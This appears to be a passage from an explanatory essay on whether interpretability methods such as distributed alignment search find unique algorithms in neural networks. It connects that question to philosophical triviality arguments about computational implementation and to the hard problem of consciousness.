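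### Looking for variables that no neuron holds

Trained networks are rarely as tidy as the one above. Suppose one neuron holds $a + b$ and another holds $a - b$. Neither holds $a$ alone, but their sum is $2a$, so changing both neurons by the same amount changes $a$ without changing $b$. The variable $a$ therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of the neurons' activity.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, finds such directions automatically. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are a layer's activations on the base and the source, DAS replaces $h_b$ with

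$$h_b + RR^{\top}(h_s - h_b),$$

where the columns of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. This swaps the part of the activity that lies along those directions and keeps the rest. A training procedure then adjusts $R$ until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, the network and the algorithm themselves stay fixed. Training changes only the alignment map, which re-expresses the network's activations so that parts of them can match the algorithm's variables.

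Geiger and others trained a network on a version of the same-or-different task and found no groups of neurons that matched $B_1$ and $B_2$. They found both after applying the kind of rotation that DAS learns. In 2023, they also applied DAS to the language model Alpaca. According to Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), this made interchange interventions practical beyond small, controlled settings. More recently, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses DAS to argue that Meta's language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, such as months, using ordinary base-10 addition.

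The results are often less clear-cut. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers. They could locate each number separately in the early layers, but only the total in the last layer. In the layers between, an algorithm that starts by adding the first two numbers did better than those that start with another pair, but it was only partly accurate. Only the trivial algorithm, which adds all three numbers in a single step, had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in every layer. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the network is in different computational states for different inputs, and they combine several algorithms, using each only for the inputs it fits. Leaving more inputs unexplained can make the combination more accurate.

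### Counting the explanations that fit

Méloux and colleagues tested whether the usual criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained small networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough to search exhaustively, and the first example had two hidden layers of three units each.

Starting with circuits, they ran every possible subset of the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning each unit a logical operation consistent with its activity. Each circuit had 535.8 interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total. Starting with algorithms, they took just two ways of computing XOR and found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

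These totals include many interpretations whose differences hardly matter. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network, and many differ only in what a unit would do with a combination of values it never receives. Ignoring those differences leaves six. Some of the six differ in whether a certain unit computes "not both" or "neither". The unit is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. It computes "neither" if only the highest level counts as "on", and "not both" if the middle level does too. If we let the unit have three values instead of two, we no longer have to choose.

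Some of the mappings from algorithms are also duplicates. In the same network, four of 56 formulas for XOR had perfect mappings. One assigned "at least one" and "not both" to two units, and another assigned "neither" and "both" to the same two units, so these two differed only in swapping the labels 0 and 1. But "at least one" could be assigned to either of two units, so even a single formula had more than one possible location.

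The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, although they counted only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network. The median number of mappings from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one such mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. They even found several explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logical function.

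Méloux and colleagues found that training a network on several functions together reduced the number of explanations for each, perhaps because the functions had to share the same few units. The number fell as they increased the functions from one to four, with no clear change after that. So a network that does many things may have fewer rival explanations for each of them, but they didn't find that the rival explanations disappeared.

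They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It was too large to search completely, so they searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced what those layers did. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, it could continue into any of these, so the whole network would have at least 3,209 valid circuits. The part they searched was about as small as the XOR networks, so this is weaker evidence about large networks than it may seem.

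### Does the problem persist in language models?

Méloux and colleagues accept that language models differ greatly from the toy networks they studied, but they think anyone who expects non-uniqueness to vanish at larger scales should show why it would. More recent studies suggest it persists. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports non-unique circuits in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of a chosen group of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

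How much non-uniqueness matters depends on how the circuits differ. Two circuits can each be enough on their own, like a person's two kidneys. They conflict only if someone calls each one *the* circuit the network uses. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats different circuits as carrying out the same computation, which would make non-uniqueness fairly harmless.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits change when researchers make different but equally defensible choices in their analysis, and that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. One such choice is how to intervene on neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from other inputs.

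### Features are not unique either

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for more meaningful units. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx Dz.$$

Here $h$ is a list of activations, each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature, and each entry of $z$ is how strongly the corresponding feature is present. Most entries of $z$ are zero.

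According to Barez and colleagues, autoencoders that differ only in their random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, although common features with clear meanings are more stable. A larger dictionary can also split one feature into several, so a feature for "bank" may become one for investment banks and another for river banks. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled way to choose between the coarser and the finer division.

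The description is not unique partly because the features' directions overlap. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The activation $(2,1)$ is twice the first direction plus the second, and also the first plus the third. Both descriptions are exact and use two features. Barez and colleagues report that training a language model together with its autoencoder, so that the features' directions hardly overlap, makes the features easier to recover. This method makes the description more nearly unique by changing the network, so it doesn't show which features an ordinary model has.

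### The interpretability illusion

DAS looks for directions whose replacement has the right effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that DAS can find directions that have this effect even though the network doesn't normally use them. They called this an interpretability illusion.

They illustrate it with a network that copies a number $x$. Its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

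$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected but always 0. The third appears to carry the signal. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, replacing $h_3$ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead changes the hidden values to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This swap uses the difference in the disconnected first unit to activate the second.

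Makelov and colleagues found something similar in how GPT-2 Small handles names. They applied DAS to a layer that, according to Wang and colleagues, contributes little to the task. To try to make the model choose the wrong name, they swapped in values from sentences with the two names in the opposite order. Swapping along the direction that DAS found reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that had no connection to later layers, the reduction was only 13.5 per cent. Swapping the whole layer increased the preference by 8 per cent.

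DAS did better when Makelov and colleagues applied it to the residual stream, the running total to which all the layers add their results. The direction it found there reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. When they removed the disconnected part, the reduction was still 127.5 per cent. They therefore don't reject the method, but they want further evidence that the network uses the directions DAS finds.

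Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, deny that these are illusions in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activity normally varies in ways that later layers ignore, so even a genuine direction can have a disconnected part. They calculate that removing this part from the third unit of the copying network leaves only 20 per cent of the unit's effect, so this supposedly genuine direction also counts as an illusion.

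That figure depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the remaining direction shorter than 1 after they remove the disconnected part. If we restore its length, as a swap along a direction requires, the output is 5 again. But the allegedly illusory direction also gives 5 when its length is restored. The copying network has only one output, so only one direction matters to that output, and this test reduces every other direction to it. The example therefore doesn't show that the test rejects good directions or that it catches bad ones.

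Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The directions that Makelov and colleagues found in layers of this type changed the model's choice of name in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, although the model normally gets 91.6 per cent of the sentences right. By comparison, IIA was around 85 per cent in the work on Alpaca. Wu and colleagues conclude that DAS found nothing in those GPT-2 layers. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so one of them can matter without changing the final choice. This is a good reason to measure preferences, but it doesn't show whether the network normally uses the directions.

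### Can a part have a larger effect than the whole?

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) revisit the odd finding that swapping one direction in a network's state can change the output more than swapping the whole state. They prove that if we divide the state into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts move the output in the opposite direction.

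In the copying network the sum is exact. Swapping $h_3$ raises the output by 4. Swapping along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ also raises it by 4, and swapping along the direction perpendicular to both $h_3$ and that halfway direction lowers it by 4. The total is $4 + 4 - 4 = 4$, which has the same form as the earlier $x - x + x$. Wu and colleagues similarly say that the network copies its input in two different ways.

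Whether one of the two directions is an illusion therefore depends on whether the individual units are the network's real parts. Makelov and colleagues admit that this choice is artificial in their example, because rotating the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction look like the genuine one. They think real language models are different, because a comparable rotation would have to mix components that are separate in the model's design.

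Tanyel and Ayvaz also explain why DAS tends to find directions with such large effects. Its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger changes in the output, so it favours directions whose effects other parts of the state would normally cancel. In one language model judging a film review, a direction just before the output had three times the effect of changing the whole input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the whole input instead, most of the excess disappeared, and they found the same pattern in 14 models. A larger effect is therefore not, by itself, evidence that DAS has found a better location for a variable. They recommend comparing the effect of every learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole state, which involves no training.

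The two sides have also moved closer. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the original paper's conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Someone who wants to predict or control a network may not care whether other mappings fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute about illusions is about what the mapping is for, since a direction that DAS finds can be useful for control even if it misdescribes how the network normally works. Williams and colleagues question whether a network has "One True Decomposition" at all. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which division is correct, and different divisions of a network may likewise suit different purposes.

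This is a good answer to the worry that a network has both large and small components. It doesn't fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who kept the purpose and the level of description fixed and still found rival explanations for the same behaviour of the same few units.

Another response is that the criteria are too weak. Méloux and colleagues point out that causal abstraction, unlike IIA as researchers now use it, requires an account of all the network's states, including a causal reason for leaving out any component. In the $x - x + x$ network, someone who proposed the third unit as the circuit would have to explain what the other two do, and would find that they cancel. The full account is better than either one-unit circuit and removes the need to choose between them.

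Adding a preference for simplicity is a less promising way to make the mapping unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that many incompatible circuits are both accurate and as small as possible. It also argues that anyone who believes a network follows one particular algorithm needs evidence that singles out that algorithm, and so can't treat non-uniqueness as a minor issue.

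Méloux and colleagues also consider that explanations of networks may never be unique. Physicists can describe the same motions with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison fits the formulas that differ only in how they label 0 and 1. It fits less well when explanations disagree about which units carry out a step, because experiments on those units can show whether the step happens in one of them, in both or in some combination.

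The number of mappings that fit also depends on how freely researchers may re-describe a network. Geiger and colleagues imagine a system for the same-or-different task that computes the final answer directly from the four objects. It also records whether the first pair matches, but never uses this record. The record and the answer together determine whether the second pair matches, so a suitable re-description turns the system into the three-step algorithm. Setting $B_1$ in the algorithm then corresponds to changing which function the system computes, not just changing a value.

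Many people would deny that such a system follows the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that it does in a minimal sense, but that this may explain little, especially about how the system would handle new inputs. DAS avoids such cases by allowing only rotations, but researchers have found small networks that store information in ways no rotation reveals. If researchers allow any re-description, a theorem by Sutter and colleagues implies that, under mild conditions, every algorithm can be mapped onto every network that solves the task.

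## Can every system be mapped onto every computation?

Philosophers worried about unrestricted mappings long before anyone searched neural networks for algorithms. Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* describes an example from the 1970s, in which Ian Hinckfuss imagined a bucket of water standing in the sun. Hinckfuss pointed out that if we sort the water's states suitably, we can describe the bucket as having the functional organisation of a human being.

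This was an early triviality argument. Such arguments concern implementation, the relation between a physical system and a computation it carries out. They aim to show that nearly every system meets some proposed condition for implementation, so that we learn nothing about a system from its meeting the condition. If the conditions researchers use for neural networks are trivial in this way, we learn nothing about how a network works by finding an algorithm in it.

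In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program. He contrasted computers with carburettors, which have to produce a certain physical effect and so can't be made of just any material. But on the standard definition, anything is a computer if we can assign 0s and 1s to its states.

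Searle didn't prove his claim about the wall, but according to Shagrir, Jack Copeland proved a version of it in 1996. The proof assumes that the computer's registers, which hold the numbers it is working on, can be in different parts of the wall at different times. Copeland disliked the result and then criticised the account of implementation that leads to it.

### Putnam's rock

In 1988, Hilary Putnam gave a more detailed argument about finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. He assumed roughly what philosophers now call the simple mapping account. As *Computation in Context* (2024) states it, a system implements an automaton if some mapping $f$ from physical states to the automaton's states preserves the automaton's transitions. This means that whenever the system is in a state $p_1$ and the automaton's rules lead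 from $f(p_1)$ to $m_2$, the system must go into a state $p_2$ for which $f(p_2) = m_2$.

Take a rock, and an automaton that alternates between two states: A, B, A, B. The rock's total physical state, down to the last molecule, keeps changing. Let $s_1$ cover all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, $s_2$ those in the second minute, and so on up to $s_4$. Now let A be "$s_1$ or $s_3$" and B be "$s_2$ or $s_4$":

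$$f(s_1) = f(s_3) = A, \qquad f(s_2) = f(s_4) = B.$$

Over the four minutes the rock goes from A to B, back to A and then to B again, just as the rules require.

The same rock also implements an automaton that goes A, B, C, A. We define A as "$s_1$ or $s_4$", B as $s_2$ and C as $s_3$. The method would fail if the rock were in the same total state in the first and second minutes, since that state would have to count as both A and B. Putnam therefore assumed that ordinary systems never repeat a total state, partly because radiation from their surroundings constantly affects them.

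We can only write down this mapping once we know what the rock does, so the mapping doesn't help us predict anything. Saying "the rock went into B because it was in A" also doesn't explain why the rock changed.

A rock doesn't take inputs and return outputs, so for automata that do, Putnam made the more limited claim that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements *every* automaton with those inputs and outputs. If he was right, saying that a system follows a certain algorithm only describes its input-output behavior.

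### Clocks, dials and records

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that implementation also depends on what a system would have done in other circumstances. If the sun had come out in the second minute, the rock might have ended up in a state that isn't part of B, although the automaton always goes from A to B. The automaton may also have rules that it doesn't use on a particular run, such as a rule that a third state, C, leads to A. Something in the rock should correspond to C and lead to A if it occurs, but Putnam's mapping leaves this out. The rock matches only the automaton's series of states in a single run, called a trace.

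In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues that computation can't ground experience, using only the weaker result that every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run over a finite time. But a trace isn't enough for an explanation, because it doesn't show what would have happened if things had been different.

Chalmers shows that the argument still works when we require the right counterfactuals. Suppose the rock contains a "clock", a part that reliably goes through a fixed series of states. Suppose it also contains a "dial", a part that stays as somebody sets it, such as a mark on the surface. We map the first four clock states to A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and to C, A, B, A when it is at 2. Every rule now holds reliably, including the rule for C. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since they can only follow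 a fixed path from each starting state.

Adding inputs does not fully solve the problem. Chalmers compares two machines that return 0 whatever number they receive. One does nothing else, while the other first works out whether the number is prime. If we give the first machine a dial and a record of all its past inputs, it implements the second. The record leaves the machine in a different physical state after every possible series of inputs, so we can map each state to the one the prime-testing machine would have reached. But we would have to do all the prime testing ourselves to write down the mapping.

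### States made of separate parts

Chalmers's solution is to divide an automaton's states into components. He calls the result a combinatorial state automaton (CSA). Its components are like the cells of a computer's memory. The next value of each component depends on the current values of some or all of the components, along with any input. A physical system implements a CSA only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system and the rules hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur.

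To see what this excludes, consider a CSA with two components, $X$ and $Y$, and the rules

$$X' = Y, \qquad Y' = [X \neq Y],$$

where $X'$ and $Y'$ are the next values, so $Y'$ is 1 when $X$ and $Y$ differ and 0 when they match. If it starts at $(0,1)$, it goes to $(1,1)$, then $(1,0)$, then back to $(0,1)$. We can try Putnam's method on the two halves of a rock, writing $l_1$ to $l_4$ for the states of the left half and $r_1$ to $r_4$ for those of the right:

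| Minute | Left half | $X$ | Right half | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $l_1$ | 0 | $r_1$ | 1 |
| 2 | $l_2$ | 1 | $r_2$ | 1 |
| 3 | $l_3$ | 1 | $r_3$ | 0 |
| 4 | $l_4$ | 0 | $r_4$ | 1 |

This matches the run. But suppose the left half is in $l_2$ while the right half is in $r_1$. This combination counts as $(1,1)$, so the next state should be $(1,0)$. But if each half continues its own series, the halves go into $l_3$ and $r_2$, which count as $(1,1)$ again. The mapping fails because the halves don't affect each other as the rules require. The same requirement excludes a clock with a dial and, almost certainly, Searle's wall.

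It still lets in some systems that it shouldn't. Chalmers describes one with three components, each of which records everything that all three contained at the previous step. Each component's state then reveals the system's whole previous state, so we can always find a suitable mapping. The records at least triple in length at every step and are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times their original length after 100 steps, so nobody will ever encounter such a system. Chalmers thinks it shouldn't count as an implementation anyway, and suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each rule, although he leaves open how to define one.

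The requirement may also exclude too much. A computer with virtual memory moves data to wherever there is free space, so a component of its program may not stay in one physical region. But some requirement like this is necessary, because Chalmers shows that if the components may overlap freely, a CSA is no harder to implement than an automaton whose states have no parts.

Searle expected that a stricter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar, but he thought a deeper problem would remain, because nothing in physics makes a voltage a 1 or a 0 and somebody has to assign these values. Chalmers replies that observers can choose which computation to ask about, but whether the system implements it is an objective matter. For example, an electrical gate whose output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage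 means 1, and "or" if high voltage means 0. Searle is therefore right that part of the description is up to us, but most of it isn't, because no way of labelling the voltages will make the gate compute XOR.

Excluding trivial mappings can still leave more than one. Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* argues against Chalmers that, even on his account, some systems implement several different complex automata at the same time.

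### Other restrictions

Many people first object to Putnam's rock example because "$s_1$ or $s_3$" isn't a natural physical state. Chalmers doubts that there is an objective difference between natural and unnatural states that would settle the matter. We also have to group the states of ordinary computers, because no computer is ever in exactly the same total state twice. "This memory cell holds a 1" covers a huge number of different physical states.

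In *The Swapping Constraint*, Schiller proposes a test for which states belong together. His example comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A vending machine sells a drink for 15 cents and accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins, so it needs three states: empty, 5 cents and 10 cents. Someone could instead drop the coins into a bucket of water. Each coin would put the water into a state it had never been in before and make a unique pattern of ripples. An output device could sort these patterns into "nothing", "a drink" and "a drink and 5 cents change". With the right device, the bucket would respond correctly to every series of coins, up to some limit.

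Schiller's test is to imagine swapping two physical states that supposedly both count as "empty". An ordinary vending machine would keep working. In the bucket, the later ripples would be different, and the device would sort them wrongly unless someone rebuilt it, so the bucket fails the test. This seems right, since most of the computation went into designing the device. But the test may be too strict for systems that age. A child's brain state might not work properly if swapped into an adult's brain, even if the child and the adult carry out the same computation.

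Another proposal appeals to meaning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Theory of Mind* explains that, on semantic accounts, which computational state a system is in depends on what that state represents. A rock represents nothing, so it computes nothing. A drawback is that a brain without representations wouldn't compute either. Semantic accounts also risk circularity. Geiger and colleagues note that many philosophers think an internal state gets its content largely from its causal role in the system. If we need to know which algorithm a system implements to identify that role, we can't use the content to decide which algorithm it implements. Semantic accounts therefore need a source of content that doesn't depend on the mapping.

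Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account relies on functions instead. In *Computational implementation*, Ritchie and Piccinini (2018) start from the idea that digital computers compute and rocks apparently don't. For Piccinini, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate states according to a rule. The rule must be independent of the medium, meaning it concerns only certain differences between the states and would apply equally to voltages or cogs. "Function" has to mean more here than it does for Cummins. A rock's parts may contribute to some capacity of the rock, but none of them is *supposed* to manipulate anything, so none can do so correctly or incorrectly.

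Shagrir thinks that implementing some formal structure is necessary for computing but not sufficient, since stomachs and hurricanes implement formal structures without computing. Whether a system computes is then a separate question from which computation it carries out. Piccinini's account answers the first question well, but it helps less with the second when the system is a neural network trained for a task. Such a network clearly has a function, but several algorithms may perform that function equally well.

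### Any algorithm on any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves the theorem mentioned earlier, that every algorithm for a task fits every network that does the task if the alignment map is unrestricted. The fit holds under interventions that use values other inputs could produce, including interchange interventions. Geiger and colleagues point out that this is in effect a stronger triviality argument than the earlier philosophical ones, which Sutter and colleagues don't discuss. It resembles Putnam's claim about systems with the right inputs and outputs more than his claim about rocks, though his mappings, unlike these, usually fail when somebody intervenes.

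The theorem has five assumptions:

1. It is possible to list the inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. There must be neurons to match the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
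5. The network does the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions fairly weak. They prove that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, almost certainly meet the second assumption before training, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, because some language models may be unable to rank certain words first, but this seems rare in practice.

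The proof works roughly as follows for one layer and one variable. Since different inputs produce different activations, the alignment map can rewrite each activation as a pair $(v, x)$, where $v$ is the value of the algorithm's variable on that input and $x$ is a number that identifies the input. We then replace $v$ with its value on another input and keep $x$ the same. If the two values are equal, the activation stays the same and the network still gives the correct answer. If they differ, no input produces the new pair, so we can choose which activation the map turns it back into. We choose one that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

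The intervention then succeeds for any algorithm. As with the prime-testing machine, somebody had to work out the right answers in advance and put them into the mapping. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, in which a model fits its data by memorising them.

### Three kinds of alignment map

To find out whether researchers could learn such maps in practice, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds. The identity map leaves the activations as they are, so each variable has to have its own set of neurons. This is close to Chalmers's requirement of separate regions. A linear map rotates or reflects the activations first, as DAS does. For non-linear maps they used reversible networks, which can bend and fold the space of activations without losing information. Each block of a reversible network splits its input into two halves, $u$ and $w$, and computes

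$$u' = u + F(w), \qquad w' = w + G(u'),$$

where $F$ and $G$ can be as complicated as we like. We can always undo this by subtracting $G(u')$ from $w'$ to recover $w$, and then $F(w)$ from $u'$ to recover $u$. Adding more blocks makes the map more powerful.

They first trained a small network on the same-or-different task. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair separately had a substantially lower interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in the third layer, as in the original work on DAS. With non-linear maps, its IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. So a researcher using linear maps would conclude that the variables were easy to find early in the network and hard to find later, while one using non-linear maps would see no difference between layers.

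They then applied the maps to untrained networks with random weights. The most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80 per cent. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network does the task.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, on the task of working out who received something in sentences like the earlier one about Anna and Tom. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. With a non-linear map, IIA was essentially perfect in untrained models of every size. They could also align the algorithm, though less accurately, with fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

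In the largest model, the ability appeared after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-block map was nearly perfect throughout, even before training began. Simpler non-linear maps became perfect only later, and the linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's performance. This suggests that the linear map was detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to agree, but say they can't justify this formally. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

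Other results count against the idea that any algorithm will fit any network in practice. A third algorithm for the same-or-different task copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50 per cent with all three kinds of map, about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no task. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of learning these maps, but that difficulty arose only for this algorithm. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small, because the layers seem to contain the information.

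The theorem also implies only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map will work on new ones. The maps did work on new sentences containing names from their training examples. But when Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with none of those names, IIA was low.

### Are linear maps the right restriction?

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. Besides avoiding triviality, this restriction has some justification because the later parts of a network can easily use information that lies along a direction.

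Some networks don't store information this way. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that learned to repeat a series of symbols. The direction of the activity shows which symbol appeared, and its size shows where. Suppose the first position has a weight of 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. The series "a, b, a" then gives 1.01 in the direction for "a" and 0.1 in the direction for "b". The first and third symbols share a direction, so no rotation can separate them, yet the network can still use both. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would miss the variables this network uses.

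Linear maps may miss what a network does, but we have no principled way to decide how much more complexity to allow in a map. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers had a similar dispute about probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task instead of detecting what the network encodes. They proposed several ways to measure or penalise a probe's complexity but didn't settle on one.

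The dilemma may be less pressing for large language models. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a causal variable that a pretrained one represents non-linearly. Some features, such as the days of the week, form a circle and so need more than one dimension, but a linear map can still pick out the plane that contains the circle.

### Implementation without a good explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but don't conclude that we need a stricter definition of implementation. Their example is the system described earlier that records whether the first pair matches but never uses the record. They call this circuit $M^*$:

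$$D_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad D_2 = [[A_1 = A_2] = [A_3 = A_4]], \qquad C = D_2.$$

We can translate $M^*$ into the algorithm that checks each pair separately by letting $B_1 = D_1$ and $B_2 = [D_1 = D_2]$.

Suppose the objects are $(1,1,1,0)$. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so both the algorithm and $M^*$ answer no. If we set $B_1$ to 0 in the algorithm, both pairs count as different and the answer becomes yes. But setting $D_1$ to 0 in $M^*$ changes nothing, because the answer doesn't depend on it. To get the right result, we also have to replace the rule for $D_2$. Setting $B_1$ to a value $b$ corresponds to

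$$D_1 = b, \qquad D_2 = [b = [A_3 = A_4]].$$

With $b = 0$, $D_2$ is now 1 whenever the second pair differs, and $M^*$ answers yes.

Geiger and colleagues argue that, on a view of causal explanation like Woodward's, it is hard to say what is wrong with this. Using the translation, we can control $M^*$ as if it were following the algorithm, answer every what-if question that the algorithm raises, and change one variable while leaving the others alone. They therefore accept that $M^*$ implements the algorithm, and explain our reluctance to say so by saying that the algorithm isn't a *good explanation* of what $M^*$ does. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* takes a similar approach to physical systems in general. It keeps a liberal account of implementation and tries to defuse the triviality arguments without adding constraints.

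In their view, the translation gives no guidance about new cases. Suppose a child can do the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If she compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also manage a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows by treating the arrows as she treated the faces, as long as she can tell "up" from "down". We couldn't expect this of a child who worked like $M^*$, because she has no separate step for the second pair in which arrows could replace faces. The two children might give identical answers in every test so far and still differ on the next one.

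Geiger and colleagues give similar reasons for wanting to know how a system will change with further training. They add that the best restriction on mappings may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. On this view, the best restriction depends on what we want to explain, so we can't expect a single rule such as "only linear maps" to work in every case.

The problem with this reply is that if every network that does a task implements every algorithm for it, we can't distinguish those networks by the algorithms they implement. We have to ask which algorithm explains each network best, and the triviality arguments apply again unless we can answer that independently. New inputs provide an independent test. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Huang and others found variables using only linear maps, then used them to predict how language models would respond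 to unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars. The map that Sutter and colleagues tried on new names failed a test of this kind. Such a test is fair only if the network itself handles the new inputs correctly, because otherwise the network might be at fault rather than the map.

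## Does locating the functions of consciousness explain it?

Chalmers developed his account of implementation partly to defend the view that a system running the right computation would have a mind. But he argues that even a complete account of a system's functions would not explain why it has experiences. These views are compatible, because a system's functions might determine whether it is conscious without explaining why it is.

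### What is there to explain?

Someone who looks at a ripe tomato can tell that it is red, say so, remember it later and pick it instead of a green one. Seeing red also feels like something to that person. The philosopher Ned Block distinguished these two aspects of consciousness in 1995 (Elamrani, 2025, *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*). Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and decisions, while phenomenal consciousness is the felt quality of experience.

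In the same year, Chalmers argued that accounts of function explain only the things that conscious beings do. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. To explain how a person performs a function, such as reporting a colour, it is enough to describe a mechanism that performs it.
2. Discriminating, reporting, remembering and controlling action are all functions.
3. Having an experience is not just performing a function. Once we have explained how a person does all these things, we can still sensibly ask why doing them comes with experience instead of happening "in the dark".
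4. So describing the mechanisms that perform these functions does not explain experience.

Chalmers called the problems of explaining the functions "easy", although he expected them to take a century or two to solve. The hard problem is to explain why there is any experience at all.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. Chalmers supports it by imagining a zombie, a creature with a person's functional organisation but no experience. He thinks we can conceive of a zombie without contradiction. But we can't conceive of a coffee maker that makes no coffee even though hot water rises, runs through the grounds and drips into the jug as usual. Block had earlier imagined giving radios to the billion people of China, so that together they would reproduce the functional organisation of one person's mind. He found it implausible that the population as a whole would feel anything.

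Chalmers thinks that a real machine with the same functional organisation as a human brain would have experience. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to inputs exactly as the neurons did. The person would go on saying that tomatoes look bright red. Chalmers finds it implausible that the experience would fade while the person kept saying this, so he thinks that laws of nature tie experience to functional organisation. Such a law would help us predict which systems are conscious but wouldn't explain why they are, just as Snell's law predicts the angle at which light bends but doesn't explain why it bends.

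### Functionalist and illusionist replies

Functionalists reject the third step. In their view, being in pain just is being in a state that injuries typically cause and that leads to wincing, complaining and avoiding whatever caused it. They often compare the hard problem with old doubts about whether chemistry could explain life. Once biologists had explained growth, reproduction and metabolism, nobody needed a further explanation of why things that do all this are alive. Chalmers replies that people were puzzled about how matter could perform the functions of life, whereas experience puzzles them even when they set the functions aside. His reply describes the puzzle correctly, but it doesn't show that the puzzle would remain if we had a detailed account of the functions.

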